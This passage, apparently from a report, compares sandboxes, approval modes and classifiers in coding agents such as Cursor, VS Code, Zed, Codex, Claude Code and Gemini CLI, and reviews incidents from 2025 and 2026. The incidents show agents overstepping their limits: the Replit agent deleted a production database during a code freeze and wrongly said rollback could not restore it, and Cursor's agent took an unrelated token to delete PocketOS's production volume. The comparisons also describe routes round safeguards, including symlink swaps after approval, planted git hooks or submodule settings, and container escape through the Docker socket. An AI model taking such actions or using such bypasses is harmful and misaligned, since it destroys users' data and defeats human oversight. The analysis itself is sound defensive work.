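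The change also makes agents more likely to request to leave the sandbox. In February 2026, users normally decided on these requests. Under Auto-review, the classifier decides first, so the protection depends more on its accuracy.

### Two usage figures from February 2026

Haugland and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Cursor doesn't explain what counted as a stop, how many people took part or how it chose the two groups. The result depends heavily on which settings people in the unsandboxed group used. Those using Ask Every Time would have had many interruptions, making the sandbox look better, while those using Run Everything would have had almost none. Developers who used the sandbox may also have been doing simpler work. Like Anthropic's 84%, the figure doesn't measure safety.

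Cursor also reported that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. Some of the others may not have used the terminal, and some may have come from people whose accounts or models didn't yet support the sandbox, so the figure doesn't show how many users turned it off. The best measure of that would be the share of requests that ran in Run Everything mode, which Cursor doesn't give.

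Both figures are from before Auto-review became the recommended default, so they don't show how many people use the sandbox now.

### A commit nobody approved

In October 2025, a Cursor user on macOS found that the agent had run `git commit` without asking, although the command wasn't on their allowlist. They described the problem in *Dangerous change in last update!*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The command had run automatically because it was in the sandbox.

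Cursor's sandbox works on the real project folder, so the first reply was wrong to say that the sandbox was safer because it didn't affect the user's real files. The user pointed out that the commit was real too, and worried that unreviewed code could enter the project under their name. They found settings that asked about every command and settings that ran unlisted ones, but none that simply followed their allowlist. Another reply suggested going back to the "Legacy Terminal Tool", which made the sandbox options disappear.

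The sandbox worked as designed, since a commit changes only files inside the project. But this user had left `git commit` off the allowlist because they wanted to decide when to commit, which has little to do with protecting the rest of the computer. Cursor took that decision away by treating everything in the sandbox as approved.

The version 2.0 notice lists a separate option that allows git writes without approval, so leaving that option off should have restored the approval prompt for commits. In Auto-review, a plain-English instruction may not help, because the classifier reviews calls that run outside the sandbox, and a commit can run inside it.

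VS Code has the same problem. A user can set a rule that a particular command always needs approval, but VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that Copilot may approve a sandboxed command before it checks the rule, so the command runs without a prompt.

### Which sites a sandboxed command can reach

Cursor's first sandbox blocked all network access. By default, the sandbox now allows connections to any domains the user has added and to a built-in list of nearly 100 entries. Many are package registries, such as those for JavaScript, Python and Rust. The list also includes `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and every subdomain of `googleapis.com` and `cloudflarestorage.com`.

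Those last two include rented storage, so they leave the same gap as `amazonaws.com` on Claude's cloud list. By default, Cursor also lets the agent read files outside the workspace, so the malicious install script from earlier could probably read the developer's SSH key and upload it to the attacker's Google or Cloudflare storage account. Package registries are another possible route, since developers also upload packages to them.

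A shorter allowlist would stop more leaks but break more builds. The default list includes `binaries.prisma.sh` and `playwright.azureedge.net`, which supply downloads for Prisma and Playwright. If an address like these is missing, an installation can fail even when the main registry is reachable. The agent may then ask to run the whole installation outside the sandbox, where it has full network access. An overly strict list can therefore reduce control over egress, especially if the classifier approves the request.

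Users who know which sites a project needs can choose "sandbox.json Only", which ignores the built-in list. Since October 2026, users have also been able to limit reading to the workspace, a list of approved paths and the system files that common tools need. This limit would stop the script in the example from reading the SSH key, even if the script could still reach a storage service.

### Approval levels in VS Code

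VS Code offers several agents, including Claude and Codex, which have their own permission modes. Its own agent, GitHub Copilot, has three levels:

| Permission level | Who approves an action |
| :- | :- |
| Manual permissions (default) | The user, unless a saved or built-in rule allows it |
| Assisted permissions | A model, with the user deciding on anything the model doesn't approve |
| Allow all | Nobody; every action runs |

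Manual permissions can interrupt the user often. A reporter who tested this level in March 2026, when it was called "Default Approvals", had to approve actions nine times in one early test and 13 times in another, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026). Common read-only commands run without a prompt, but commands such as `rm` need approval. Microsoft warns that these rules depend on imperfect command parsing and are "not a security boundary".

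Assisted permissions is close to the design that Wang, Li and Tian recommended in April 2026, when they couldn't find it in any product. In August, the standard version of VS Code still hid this level by default.

A separate mode called Autopilot also approves everything. It retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise make the agent wait for the user.

Users also lose approval prompts when they have Copilot work in a separate git worktree, a second copy of the project's files, from VS Code's Agents window, because these sessions always use Allow all. The worktree keeps the agent's edits apart from the user's, but it doesn't restrict commands, network access or access to other files, according to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. Someone who chooses a worktree as a precaution therefore has no prompts, and no sandbox unless they have turned it on.

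The `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` setting approves everything in every project. It is off by default, and VS Code's *AI settings reference* warns that it "disables critical security protections". The `/yolo` command also skips approvals, but only for the current session. When GitHub (2026) introduced `/yolo` in the February release, the command turned on global approval, so the newer version is safer for someone who needs to skip approvals only once.

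### VS Code's optional sandbox

VS Code's January release added an experimental terminal sandbox for macOS and Linux (GitHub, 2026). The August settings reference lists it as off by default, and Microsoft was still telling users to turn it on in its November security guidance. It remains in preview on both systems.

In VS Code, an enabled sandbox stays on in Allow all and Autopilot, so users can skip prompts without giving commands full access to their files. Microsoft also says the sandbox can cover MCP servers and language servers, which analyse code for the editor in the background. It does not cover Copilot's built-in file tools.

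Turning on the sandbox no longer blocks the network, though. In August, the `on` setting restricted both files and network access, and users had to choose a different value to leave the network open. By November, the sandbox allowed outbound access unless the user restricted it separately, according to the VS Code security guide. Even before this change, when a command needed the network, VS Code automatically retried it with wider network access but kept the file restrictions, according to GitHub's notes on the May releases (GitHub, 2026).

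According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, Copilot's command-line version has an optional sandbox that also leaves internet access on but doesn't let commands read the whole home folder. By default, it masks the user's git and GitHub credentials too, as Claude Code's sandbox can. A malicious package script would therefore have trouble finding an SSH key to send. In Cursor, the script could probably read the key but would have fewer places to send it. It could read the project's source code in both products.

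If the user approves running a command outside this sandbox, the masking no longer applies, and the command may receive real passwords and tokens.

### Zed's default sandbox

Zed has had its sandbox on by default for all users since version 1.14, released in 2026. According to Zed's announcement, the agent's terminal commands can't write outside the project, change git's own data or use the network without permission. To get more access, the agent must specify what it needs and why. The user can grant most requests once, for the current conversation or permanently.

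Zed already let users block particular commands. Its developers explain that these rules can't replace a sandbox, because a rule against `git` doesn't stop an agent from running a Python script that starts git.

The agent can't ask for write access to `.git` while staying in the sandbox, and Zed's *Sandboxing* says that even permission to write everywhere else doesn't include it. Zed's reason is the danger from planted git hooks. Other products allow more:

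| Agent | What sandboxed commands can change in git's data by default |
| :- | :- |
| Copilot CLI | Git metadata in general |
| Cursor and Claude Code | Most of it, but not hooks or configuration |
| Codex | Nothing |
| Zed | Nothing, and the user can't add an exception inside the sandbox |

Zed's rule would have prevented the surprise commit in Cursor, because committing writes to `.git`. But to let Zed's agent make a commit, the user has to let the whole command run without the sandbox, which gives the command far more access than a commit needs. Cursor and Claude Code can allow the commit and still protect the hooks.

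The agent can also get around the rule without touching the protected folder. In Zed's example, the agent creates a submodule (a repository inside the project) whose git settings it controls. Those settings can start a program when the developer later runs git in an ordinary terminal. Some terminals run git every time they display a prompt, so the developer might not have to type a command.

### Approving one folder and getting another

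Zed's developers also had to make sure that a user's approval applied only to the folder shown in the prompt. Suppose an agent that can already write to `/foo` asks for access to `/foo/bar`, and the user approves because the request looks harmless. Just before the sandbox starts, the agent replaces `/foo/bar` with a symbolic link that points to the user's home folder. A sandbox that didn't check for this swap would follow the link and let the agent write to the home folder. The agent could then add an attacker's SSH key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the computer.

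The agent has only a few hundred microseconds to make the switch, but it can keep trying. On Linux, Zed prevents the attack by keeping a reference to the folder it checked instead of looking up the name again. If the folder has changed, the command doesn't run.

Zed is less strict when the sandbox can't start. If bubblewrap is missing or doesn't work on Linux, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning in the output. Claude Code also fails open like this by default.

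Zed's `allow_unsandboxed` setting turns off the sandbox for all of the agent's terminal commands and removes the limits on web fetches. Zed saves permanent approvals in the same group of settings, so a user who permanently approves running one command without the sandbox may also turn it off for every later command. Zed advises users to approve an unsandboxed command only when it can't work any other way.

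The sandbox also covers only the terminal and web fetch tools of Zed's own agent. Zed can run other companies' agents in the same window but doesn't sandbox them, so their only protection is what is built into them or what the user sets up.

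## Agents that ship without a sandbox, and the containers users put around them

Some coding agents have no sandbox. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined eleven agent systems in *Harness Engineering* and listed no sandbox for five of them. Users of those agents have to provide isolation themselves, usually with a container or a virtual machine. So do people who skip approvals in other products and want another way to limit damage.

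### Eleven systems compared

Barbaste and colleagues read each system's source code and compared the designs on seven points, including how each system isolates commands. They used the July 2026 releases of every system except Claude Code, for which they used source code that leaked in March. They didn't test how well the sandboxes work.

An agent may also have a sandbox that is off by default. The table combines the study's findings with the defaults that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document for their own products.

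| System | Isolation available | Default on the user's computer |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex | Sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows | On |
| Gemini CLI | Sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows, including containers | Off |
| Claude Code | Sandbox for macOS and Linux | Off |
| OpenHands | Docker, Apptainer or remote workspaces | Depends on the workspace |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity or bubblewrap | Depends on the configuration |
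| Hermes | Six places to run commands, including containers and remote machines | No isolation if commands run locally |
| Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None | No isolation |

Six of the eleven systems offer some form of isolation, although in Hermes it depends on where the user chooses to run commands. Codex is the only one that clearly confines commands on the user's computer without setup.

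The researchers chose the systems for variety, so the five out of eleven without a sandbox aren't an estimate of market share. One of the five, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that passes coding work to other agents, which leaves four of the ten coding agents without a sandbox. These four aren't obscure. OpenCode, for example, had about 184,000 stars on GitHub in July, more than any other dedicated coding agent, although stars measure interest rather than use.

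*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), an earlier study of 13 open-source agents, lists isolation among the features on which designs converge. The difference may come from the samples, because Rombaut included many agents that solve benchmark problems automatically, which have less need for a developer's own tools and accounts.

Building a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, but a lack of resources doesn't fully explain why some agents ship without one. In Barbaste and colleagues' April sample, the two largest systems were the only two with sandboxes for all three operating systems. That pattern didn't hold in the July sample, where Hermes and OpenCode each have more than half a million lines of code but no operating system sandbox. Smaller projects could also reuse the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on.

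### What these agents have instead

OpenCode relies on permission rules, and by default the agent can run commands inside the project without asking. OpenCode prompts the user when the agent tries to work outside the project, read a `.env` file or repeat itself in a loop. It parses each shell command to find the file paths, so a command that copies the developer's SSH key should trigger a prompt. The malicious `npm install` from earlier doesn't contain the key's path, so it would run without a prompt, and its script could read the key and send it to the attacker.

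A new OpenCode user therefore starts with little more protection than a Claude Code user who has skipped permissions. OpenCode is stricter about saved rules. If a user chooses to always allow a `git commit` command, OpenCode saves a rule for `git commit`, not every git command. Its developers have also written a second version of the permission system that denies actions by default.

Mistral Vibe, from the French AI company Mistral, prompts the user more often. It runs common read-only commands such as `ls` automatically but requires approval for most others, unless the user turns on a setting that bypasses permissions. It can put the agent's edits in a separate git worktree, but as in VS Code, the worktree isn't a sandbox.

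The lack of a sandbox probably matters less in Aider, one of the oldest coding agents. According to Rombaut, Aider gives the model no tools to call, and the user chooses which files to work on. Commands still run directly on the user's machine. Aider seems unlikely to get a built-in sandbox, because its last stable release was in February 2026 and volunteers now maintain it.

OpenClaw connects an assistant to more than 20 messaging services, including WhatsApp and Slack. Barbaste and colleagues found that version 2026.6.11 ran locally with no sandbox. Its main controls restrict who can message the assistant and which functions each connection can use. These controls keep strangers from giving the assistant orders directly, but they don't limit what a command can reach when the assistant runs it while handling an approved user's request.

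Hermes, another assistant that writes code, adjusts its checks to how isolated the commands are. When commands run locally, it looks for 47 dangerous patterns. It skips those checks in a container, unless the user has connected a folder from the host. It always blocks a shorter list of commands, including ones that wipe a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off. All of these checks examine the text of a command, so a script can do the same damage without matching a pattern.

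### Pi's case for having no sandbox

Pi, an agent with a deliberately small core, has no sandbox on principle. Its built-in tools run with the user's full permissions and without approval prompts. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Pi's security documentation argues that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The documentation also states that Pi can't protect users from instructions planted in the context files it loads from a project.

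Pi asks whether the user trusts a project before loading extensions and other configuration from it. Its documentation says this check is "not a sandbox", and Pi loads context files whether or not the user trusts the project.

Users who want more protection can add it through extensions. One example extension, about 80 lines long, asks for confirmation before running commands such as `rm -rf` and `sudo`. Other extensions run Pi's tools inside Anthropic's sandbox package or a small virtual machine.

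Pi's argument about false confidence is reasonable. Claude Code's Bash sandbox doesn't cover file tools or MCP servers, and a user who sees "sandbox on" could easily assume it does. But the argument is strongest against checks inside the agent. In Codex, the operating system enforces the limits on each command, and even partial limits enforced this way can stop a stolen key from leaving the machine. The risk of misunderstanding is a reason to explain what a sandbox covers, but it doesn't show that people are safer without one, especially if they install Pi without reading its security documentation.

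### Does Gemini CLI's `--yolo` turn on the sandbox?

Users can turn on the sandbox in Google's Gemini CLI with the `--sandbox` flag, an environment variable or a settings file. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, the sandbox is also on by default with `--yolo`, which approves every action automatically. That would be the opposite of Codex, where `--yolo` removes both the approvals and the sandbox.

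Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether `--yolo` enables the sandbox. *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* leaves the flag out of its list of ways to enable the sandbox, and the flag's entry in the configuration guide mentions only approvals. Passing `--sandbox` as well is the surest way to turn the sandbox on. Users can also check whether a session is sandboxed by asking Gemini CLI to run `env | grep SANDBOX`.

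Even if the flag works as the configuration guide describes, users can also enter the same mode by pressing Ctrl+Y during a session, according to *YOLO Mode*, a guide from the container software company Docker. Changing Gemini CLI's sandbox setting requires a restart, so someone who starts without a sandbox and then presses Ctrl+Y presumably has neither a sandbox nor approval prompts.

The protection also depends on the type of sandbox. A Docker container can access the current project folder and any other folders the user mounts, which are read-only by default, so the malicious install script couldn't read an SSH key in the developer's home folder. On a Mac, the default Seatbelt profile limits where commands can write but allows broad reading and open network access. It would prevent many accidental deletions, but the same script could still read the key and send it over the network. A stricter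 profile, `strict-proxied`, limits reading to the project and sends traffic through a proxy.

When a sandboxed command needs more access, Gemini CLI can request permission for a particular folder or for the network, and that permission lasts for that run. This is narrower than Claude Code's usual approach, which is to rerun the whole command without the sandbox.

Google ended Gemini CLI service for its consumer plans on 18 June 2026 but kept it for enterprise licences. Gemini CLI's replacement, Antigravity CLI, is closed source.

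### Putting the whole agent in a box

Users can put the agent in an environment where it can do little harm and let it run without prompts, instead of approving commands one at a time. Docker (2026) argues that limits on an agent work only if something outside the agent enforces them, and that the agent should be free to work quickly within them. Docker sells software that enforces such limits, but Anthropic gives similar advice for `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

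Claude Code users have three ready-made ways to confine the whole agent, including the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers that its Bash sandbox doesn't cover.

| | Sandbox runtime | Anthropic's example dev container | Docker Sandboxes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Type of boundary | Seatbelt or bubblewrap around the agent | Docker container | MicroVM, a small virtual machine |
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Its own |
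| Project files | The real folder, once the user allows writes | The real folder, mounted in the container | A workspace synchronised with the host |
| Network | Blocked until the user allows domains | A firewall blocks all but approved destinations | The user sets the limits |

The sandbox runtime is the lightest of the three and needs the most careful configuration. Users have to allow writes to the project, the temporary folder and Claude Code's own configuration. They also have to allow connections to the addresses Claude Code uses to contact the model and sign in.

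A sandboxed session with access to the configuration could save a new hook or MCP server that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic tells users to block writes to the paths where these are saved and to install the runtime somewhere the agent can't write.

At the top level of a project, the runtime blocks writes to git hooks, shell startup files and some of Claude Code's settings. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects these files in repositories the agent creates or downloads. On Linux, it lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository the agent clones later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything an unattended session created.

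The runtime handles mistakes in its configuration more safely than Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which fails open by default. If the settings file is invalid, the runtime refuses to start. If the usual location has no settings file, it starts with the network blocked and only a few folders writable. Anthropic still calls the runtime a beta research preview.

The dev container relies mainly on its firewall, which blocks outgoing traffic except to a list of approved destinations. Anthropic publishes the container as an example for teams to copy into their own repositories, where they can change the list. Anthropic says the firewall lets a setup like this run unattended with permission prompts skipped. In this container, the script from the earlier example can't read the SSH key unless someone mounts the key there, and it can't contact the attacker's server.

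A container isn't stronger than the runtime in every way. If it mounts the whole project with write access, an agent inside it can plant a git hook that later runs on the host. Users can reduce this risk by turning on Claude Code's Bash sandbox inside the container, but that sandbox doesn't cover the file tools.

Docker Sandboxes give the agent a separate kernel and a private Docker Engine, the program that builds and runs containers. The agent can therefore start containers without access to the host's Docker Engine. This is useful to developers whose projects use Docker, because they have to exclude Docker commands from Claude Code's Bash sandbox.

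Docker makes skipping approvals the default in these sandboxes because "the boundary is infrastructure, not the agent's judgment". According to Docker's *Gemini*, these sandboxes also turn off Gemini CLI's own sandbox, ignore the user's Gemini settings from the host and handle authentication through a proxy. Someone who checked only the agent's settings would see approvals and the sandbox turned off, even though the agent was running in a virtual machine.

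Yolobox, a community tool, runs agents in a container. It starts Codex with approvals set to `never` and the sandbox set to `danger-full-access`, and starts Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. It has no equivalent flag for OpenCode or Pi, which request little or no approval by default.

### What users let into the box

An empty container limits both the damage an agent can do and the work it can do. Docker describes a developer who leaves an agent alone and returns to find an open pull request. To open one, the agent needs permission to act on the developer's code server. If that permission also covers deleting branches, a virtual machine won't stop the agent from deleting them by mistake, as in the clean-up recorded in Anthropic's incident log.

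Docker's statements about secrets are hard to reconcile. Its launch post says agents in its sandboxes can still "access secrets", while its guide to YOLO mode recommends an environment with "no real secrets". Temporary credentials with narrow permissions would come closest to satisfying both.

Yolobox has options, listed on pkg.go.dev, that make it easy to let credentials back into the container. One copies in the user's GitHub token. Another forwards the SSH agent, a program that uses the user's private keys on their behalf. A script in the container couldn't copy those keys, but it could use them to log in to other machines while the session was running.

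A third option mounts the host's Docker socket, the connection used to control Docker on the developer's computer. Docker warns that this exposes the host's Docker service. An agent with that access can normally start another container with the developer's home folder mounted inside, so the first container no longer protects those files.

Yolobox also has options that tighten the boundary. Users can turn off the network, make the project read-only, or start with an empty home folder that is deleted after the session. These options are off by default, so two people who both run an agent in a container can have very different levels of protection.

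### Is skipping prompts the safer choice?

Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, goes further than Docker. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, he writes that he is more nervous about engineers who don't use the flag than about those who do.

He starts with approval fatigue. He says that someone who approves each new request because the last ten were harmless is effectively skipping permissions, except that they have to stay at the keyboard.

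His alternative is to treat the agent like a new employee. A company gives an employee accounts with limited permissions instead of reading every script the employee runs, and each service checks whether the account is allowed to perform the requested action. Those checks don't depend on a person staying alert. Fisher wants agents to have their own limited credentials and the freedom to run any script with them.

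He then compares two colleagues, Bob, who approves each command, and Alice, who skips permissions. Fisher thinks Bob is more likely to cause an accident in production, because his reluctance to skip prompts suggests that his machine has credentials he doesn't trust Claude with, and he will eventually approve something he shouldn't. Fisher argues that Alice's choice "forces you to give your agent a working permissions system".

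The argument depends on Alice having limited the credentials, and the flag doesn't require that. Claude Code shows a warning the first time and then runs with whatever access she has. If Alice keeps the same production password on her laptop as Bob does, she takes on all of his risk without the protection of the prompts. That protection is small, but testers in Anthropic's study still refused about one dangerous command in seven.

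Alice may be comfortable with the flag because she has prepared for it, or because she hasn't thought about what her laptop can reach. Fisher assumes the first. Bob could also limit his agent's credentials and keep the prompts, so the safety in Fisher's example comes from limiting the credentials, not from the flag.

An agent with limited credentials also needs to be isolated from the rest of the computer. An agent on a developer's laptop normally runs as the developer, with access to the developer's other passwords and tokens. In one of Anthropic's logged incidents, an agent that hit an authentication error searched for other tokens. Giving it a restricted account wouldn't have helped if it could find the credentials for an unrestricted one in a configuration file. Limited credentials also don't stop an agent from deleting the home folder, because no outside service checks that command.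 To follow Fisher's advice properly, a user would need to put the agent in a container, a virtual machine or at least a separate account on the computer.

With that boundary in place, Fisher's advice is good. A credential without permission to delete branches would have stopped the mistaken clean-up, which a virtual machine would have allowed. His employee comparison is less convincing for prompt injection, because text in a README can redirect an agent but would rarely redirect a person. The credential still limits what the redirected agent can do.

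### How many people use a boundary?

How safe it is to skip approvals in practice depends on how many people isolate the agent first. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but it doesn't separate sessions in a container from those on an unprotected laptop. Docker's launch post has customer testimonials but no user count.

The missing number is the share of bypass sessions that ran inside a boundary. If it were 90%, about 2.5% of all interactive sessions would have had neither approvals nor outside isolation, which would mean that most people who skip approvals follow Anthropic's advice. If it were only 10%, 22.5% of sessions would have had neither, which would mean that people who skip approvals mostly ignore that advice.

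The vendors are in a good position to find out. Claude Code already detects some sandboxes when checking whether a root user may skip permissions, so Anthropic could probably count at least those sessions. Google collects the approval mode in Gemini CLI's usage statistics unless the user opts out, and it could also record whether the sandbox was on. A useful count would also need to include what the agent could access from inside the sandbox, because otherwise a container with the host's Docker socket and a full GitHub token would look as safe as one with neither.

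## Accidents with coding agents, and which control would have stopped them

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted a company's live database, everything on a designer's D: drive, a developer's home folder and the booking records of several car rental businesses. Each agent was doing routine work, with no attacker involved, when it ran a destructive command that the user hadn't asked for.

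The affected users described all four accidents publicly. Replit, Google and the hosting company Railway responded to the ones that involved their products. The evidence for the deleted home folder is weaker because it comes mainly from the user's own post.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build and host software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to stop making changes. He had also told it to show him every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025). Both were instructions to the model, and apparently nothing in the harness enforced them.

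Replit's agent was working in the development environment, where users build and test an application, but it could also change the production database, and it deleted the real data stored there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless calls the loss permanent.

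The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which news coverage emphasized, is poor evidence of why it deleted the database. A model's explanation of an earlier action is only more generated text, and this agent had already been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Replit then separated development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and began building a planning-only mode. The separation protects production data even if the model ignores an instruction, and the planning mode would give users a setting to use instead of telling the agent not to change anything.

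### Antigravity and the D: drive, November 2025

Antigravity is Google's code editor with a built-in agent. On 27 November 2025, a Greek designer known publicly as Tassos M was using it to troubleshoot an application. According to Windows Central, he had to clear a cache before restarting the application's server. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, a command that deletes everything on the D: drive without confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that attempts to recover the files largely failed.

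Tassos was using Turbo mode, which runs terminal commands without approval (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The agent therefore had the same access to the whole drive as he did, and nobody checked the command. He had copies of most of the lost files on another drive. He accepted some of the blame but thought Google was also at fault for building a tool with no protection against obviously dangerous commands.

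Google said it was investigating. Antigravity later had both "Proceed In Sandbox" and "Always Proceed" settings, although it's unclear whether the accident prompted the change. In *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that "Proceed In Sandbox" sometimes changed back to "Always Proceed" after they closed the settings window. If so, someone who had chosen the sandbox could lose it without noticing.

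### Claude Code and the home folder, December 2025

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin described what happened after they asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The agent had run this command, which Willison (2025) recorded the next day:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders, but `~/` means the user's home folder, and `rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without confirmation. In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user asked whether the damage was reversible. The home folder held their documents, the Keychain with saved passwords, and Claude Code's login. Docker says the user recovered nothing because the Mac's solid-state drive had already erased the freed space. Docker uses the case to promote its sandboxes, but many modern drives do work this way.

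Accounts of the permission mode differ. Wullman (2026) says in *Claude Code Sandboxing* that the user approved the command. Docker discusses the accident alongside `--dangerously-skip-permissions` but does not say the user had set it. A saved allow rule for `rm` would also have let the command through.

The command almost certainly ran outside the sandbox. Anthropic had released the sandbox seven weeks earlier, but it was off by default, and a sandboxed command that could write only to the project couldn't have emptied the home folder.

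Claude Code now asks for approval before running an `rm` command that would delete the home folder, even in `bypassPermissions` mode. It's unclear whether Anthropic added that check because of this accident.

### PocketOS and the borrowed token, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database.

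To do this, the agent looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The volume turned out to be the production one, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete databases. He says Railway offered no narrower kind. Railway's Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Both agree that this token had far more access than managing domains required.

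Crane doesn't name the permission mode. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox Network access*, Cursor's sandbox blocked network access by default. The request therefore probably ran outside the sandbox or with network access allowed.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

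Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API and gave this accident as the reason in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's level of access clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

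Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and when he asked it what had happened, it listed the ones it had broken. As with Lemkin's code freeze, the harness didn't enforce the instructions given to the model.

### Five controls, four accidents

The table shows whether each control, on its own, would have stopped the same command. "Inferred" marks answers that depend on the user's setup or on what a person or model would have decided. The other answers follow from the command or from the vendor's account of the accident.

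| Control | Replit | Antigravity | Claude Code | PocketOS |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Approval prompt | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Uncertain; the user may have approved the command (inferred) | Possibly (inferred) |
| File sandbox | No (inferred) | Yes, for files outside the project (inferred) | Yes, for files outside the project | No, unless it hid the token |
| Network limit | Only if it blocked the production database (inferred) | No | No | Yes, if it blocked Railway's interface |
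| Classifier | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |
| Narrower credentials | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the token couldn't delete production volumes |

In the two local deletions, the agent had the user's ordinary file permissions, so a narrower access token would have made no difference. Running the agent under a separate account on the computer that couldn't change the user's files could have helped.

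A file sandbox would have saved most of what these two people lost, but not necessarily the project they were working on. If LovesWorkin's repository was inside the home folder, as repositories often are, the sandbox would still have let the command delete it.

### Why a file sandbox doesn't protect a cloud database

When a sandboxed `rm` command tries to delete the home folder, the operating system blocks the deletion because the folder is outside the area where the command can write.

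The PocketOS command used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to send Railway a message containing the token and the volume's ID. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume on its own servers. A sandbox that restricts only where commands can write would not stop this, because the command didn't need to write to a file on the developer's computer.

A stricter sandbox could have stopped the agent earlier by blocking it from reading the token, depending on where the file was. Many sandboxes let commands read most of the computer, and even one that limits reading to the project would have let the agent read a token stored there.

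A network limit could have blocked the request. In *Railway CLI not working for Cursor agents*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer couldn't use Railway's command-line tool from Cursor's agent, and someone suggested that a restricted network was the likely cause. But anyone who wants the agent to deploy software on Railway needs to lift that restriction. Once they allow Railway's address, a list of permitted domains can't block deletions without also blocking harmless requests, because both go to the same address.

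Credentials can enforce that distinction, but only if the service offers the right kind. Railway's project tokens are limited to a particular project and environment, so a token restricted to staging couldn't have deleted the production database. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, and if those were production domains, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the database. He wants tokens that also limit which operations they allow, so that a token for managing domains can't delete anything else.

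Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server instead. It uses short-lived tokens, keeps them off the disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. His claim that its fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. An agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use, and one with shell access can still find an old token elsewhere on the computer.

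DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, also lost production systems in 2026. The AI Incident Database records that Claude Code was working on the platform in February when a `terraform destroy` command removed its database, servers and automatic backups. Terraform is a standard tool for managing cloud systems, and destroying them is one of its normal functions. Amazon's cloud service reportedly restored a copy of the data later. A sandbox that only restricted local files would have done little to prevent this loss or the one at PocketOS.

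### What a reviewer would have noticed

An approval prompt would have been most likely to help Lemkin, who had already asked to see every change. Tassos would also have had a reasonable chance of catching the mistake, because the command was short and named the whole drive.

The danger in the Claude Code command is easier to miss. Walker, a developer who wrote about the accident, notes that the first half looks fine. Someone who expects three folder names may stop reading before the `~/` at the end.

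Docker describes an even harder case from November 2025. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell took `~` to mean the home folder. A user who knew about the stray folder would have expected that command, and to catch the mistake would have needed to know that the name required quotation marks.

Another user, Mike Wolak, reported in October 2025 that Claude Code had deleted files from the root of his Linux system, destroying every file his user account owned. According to Docker, he wasn't using `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Avoiding that flag therefore doesn't guarantee protection against this kind of deletion.

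At PocketOS, the command contained the word `volumeDelete`, which should have made a careful reader stop. But it identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't show whether the volume was for testing or production. A developer who assumed that an agent working in staging would delete only staging data could have approved the command.

A classifier might have blocked these deletions, because it can compare a command with the user's request, and none of these users had asked for them. Using a token from an unrelated file is also the kind of overeager behaviour that Anthropic designed its classifier to catch. But Claude Code's auto mode came out more than three months after the home-folder deletion, and Cursor's Auto-review about five weeks after the PocketOS accident, so these cases don't show how either would have performed. Anthropic's own tests found that its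 classifier missed some dangerous actions.

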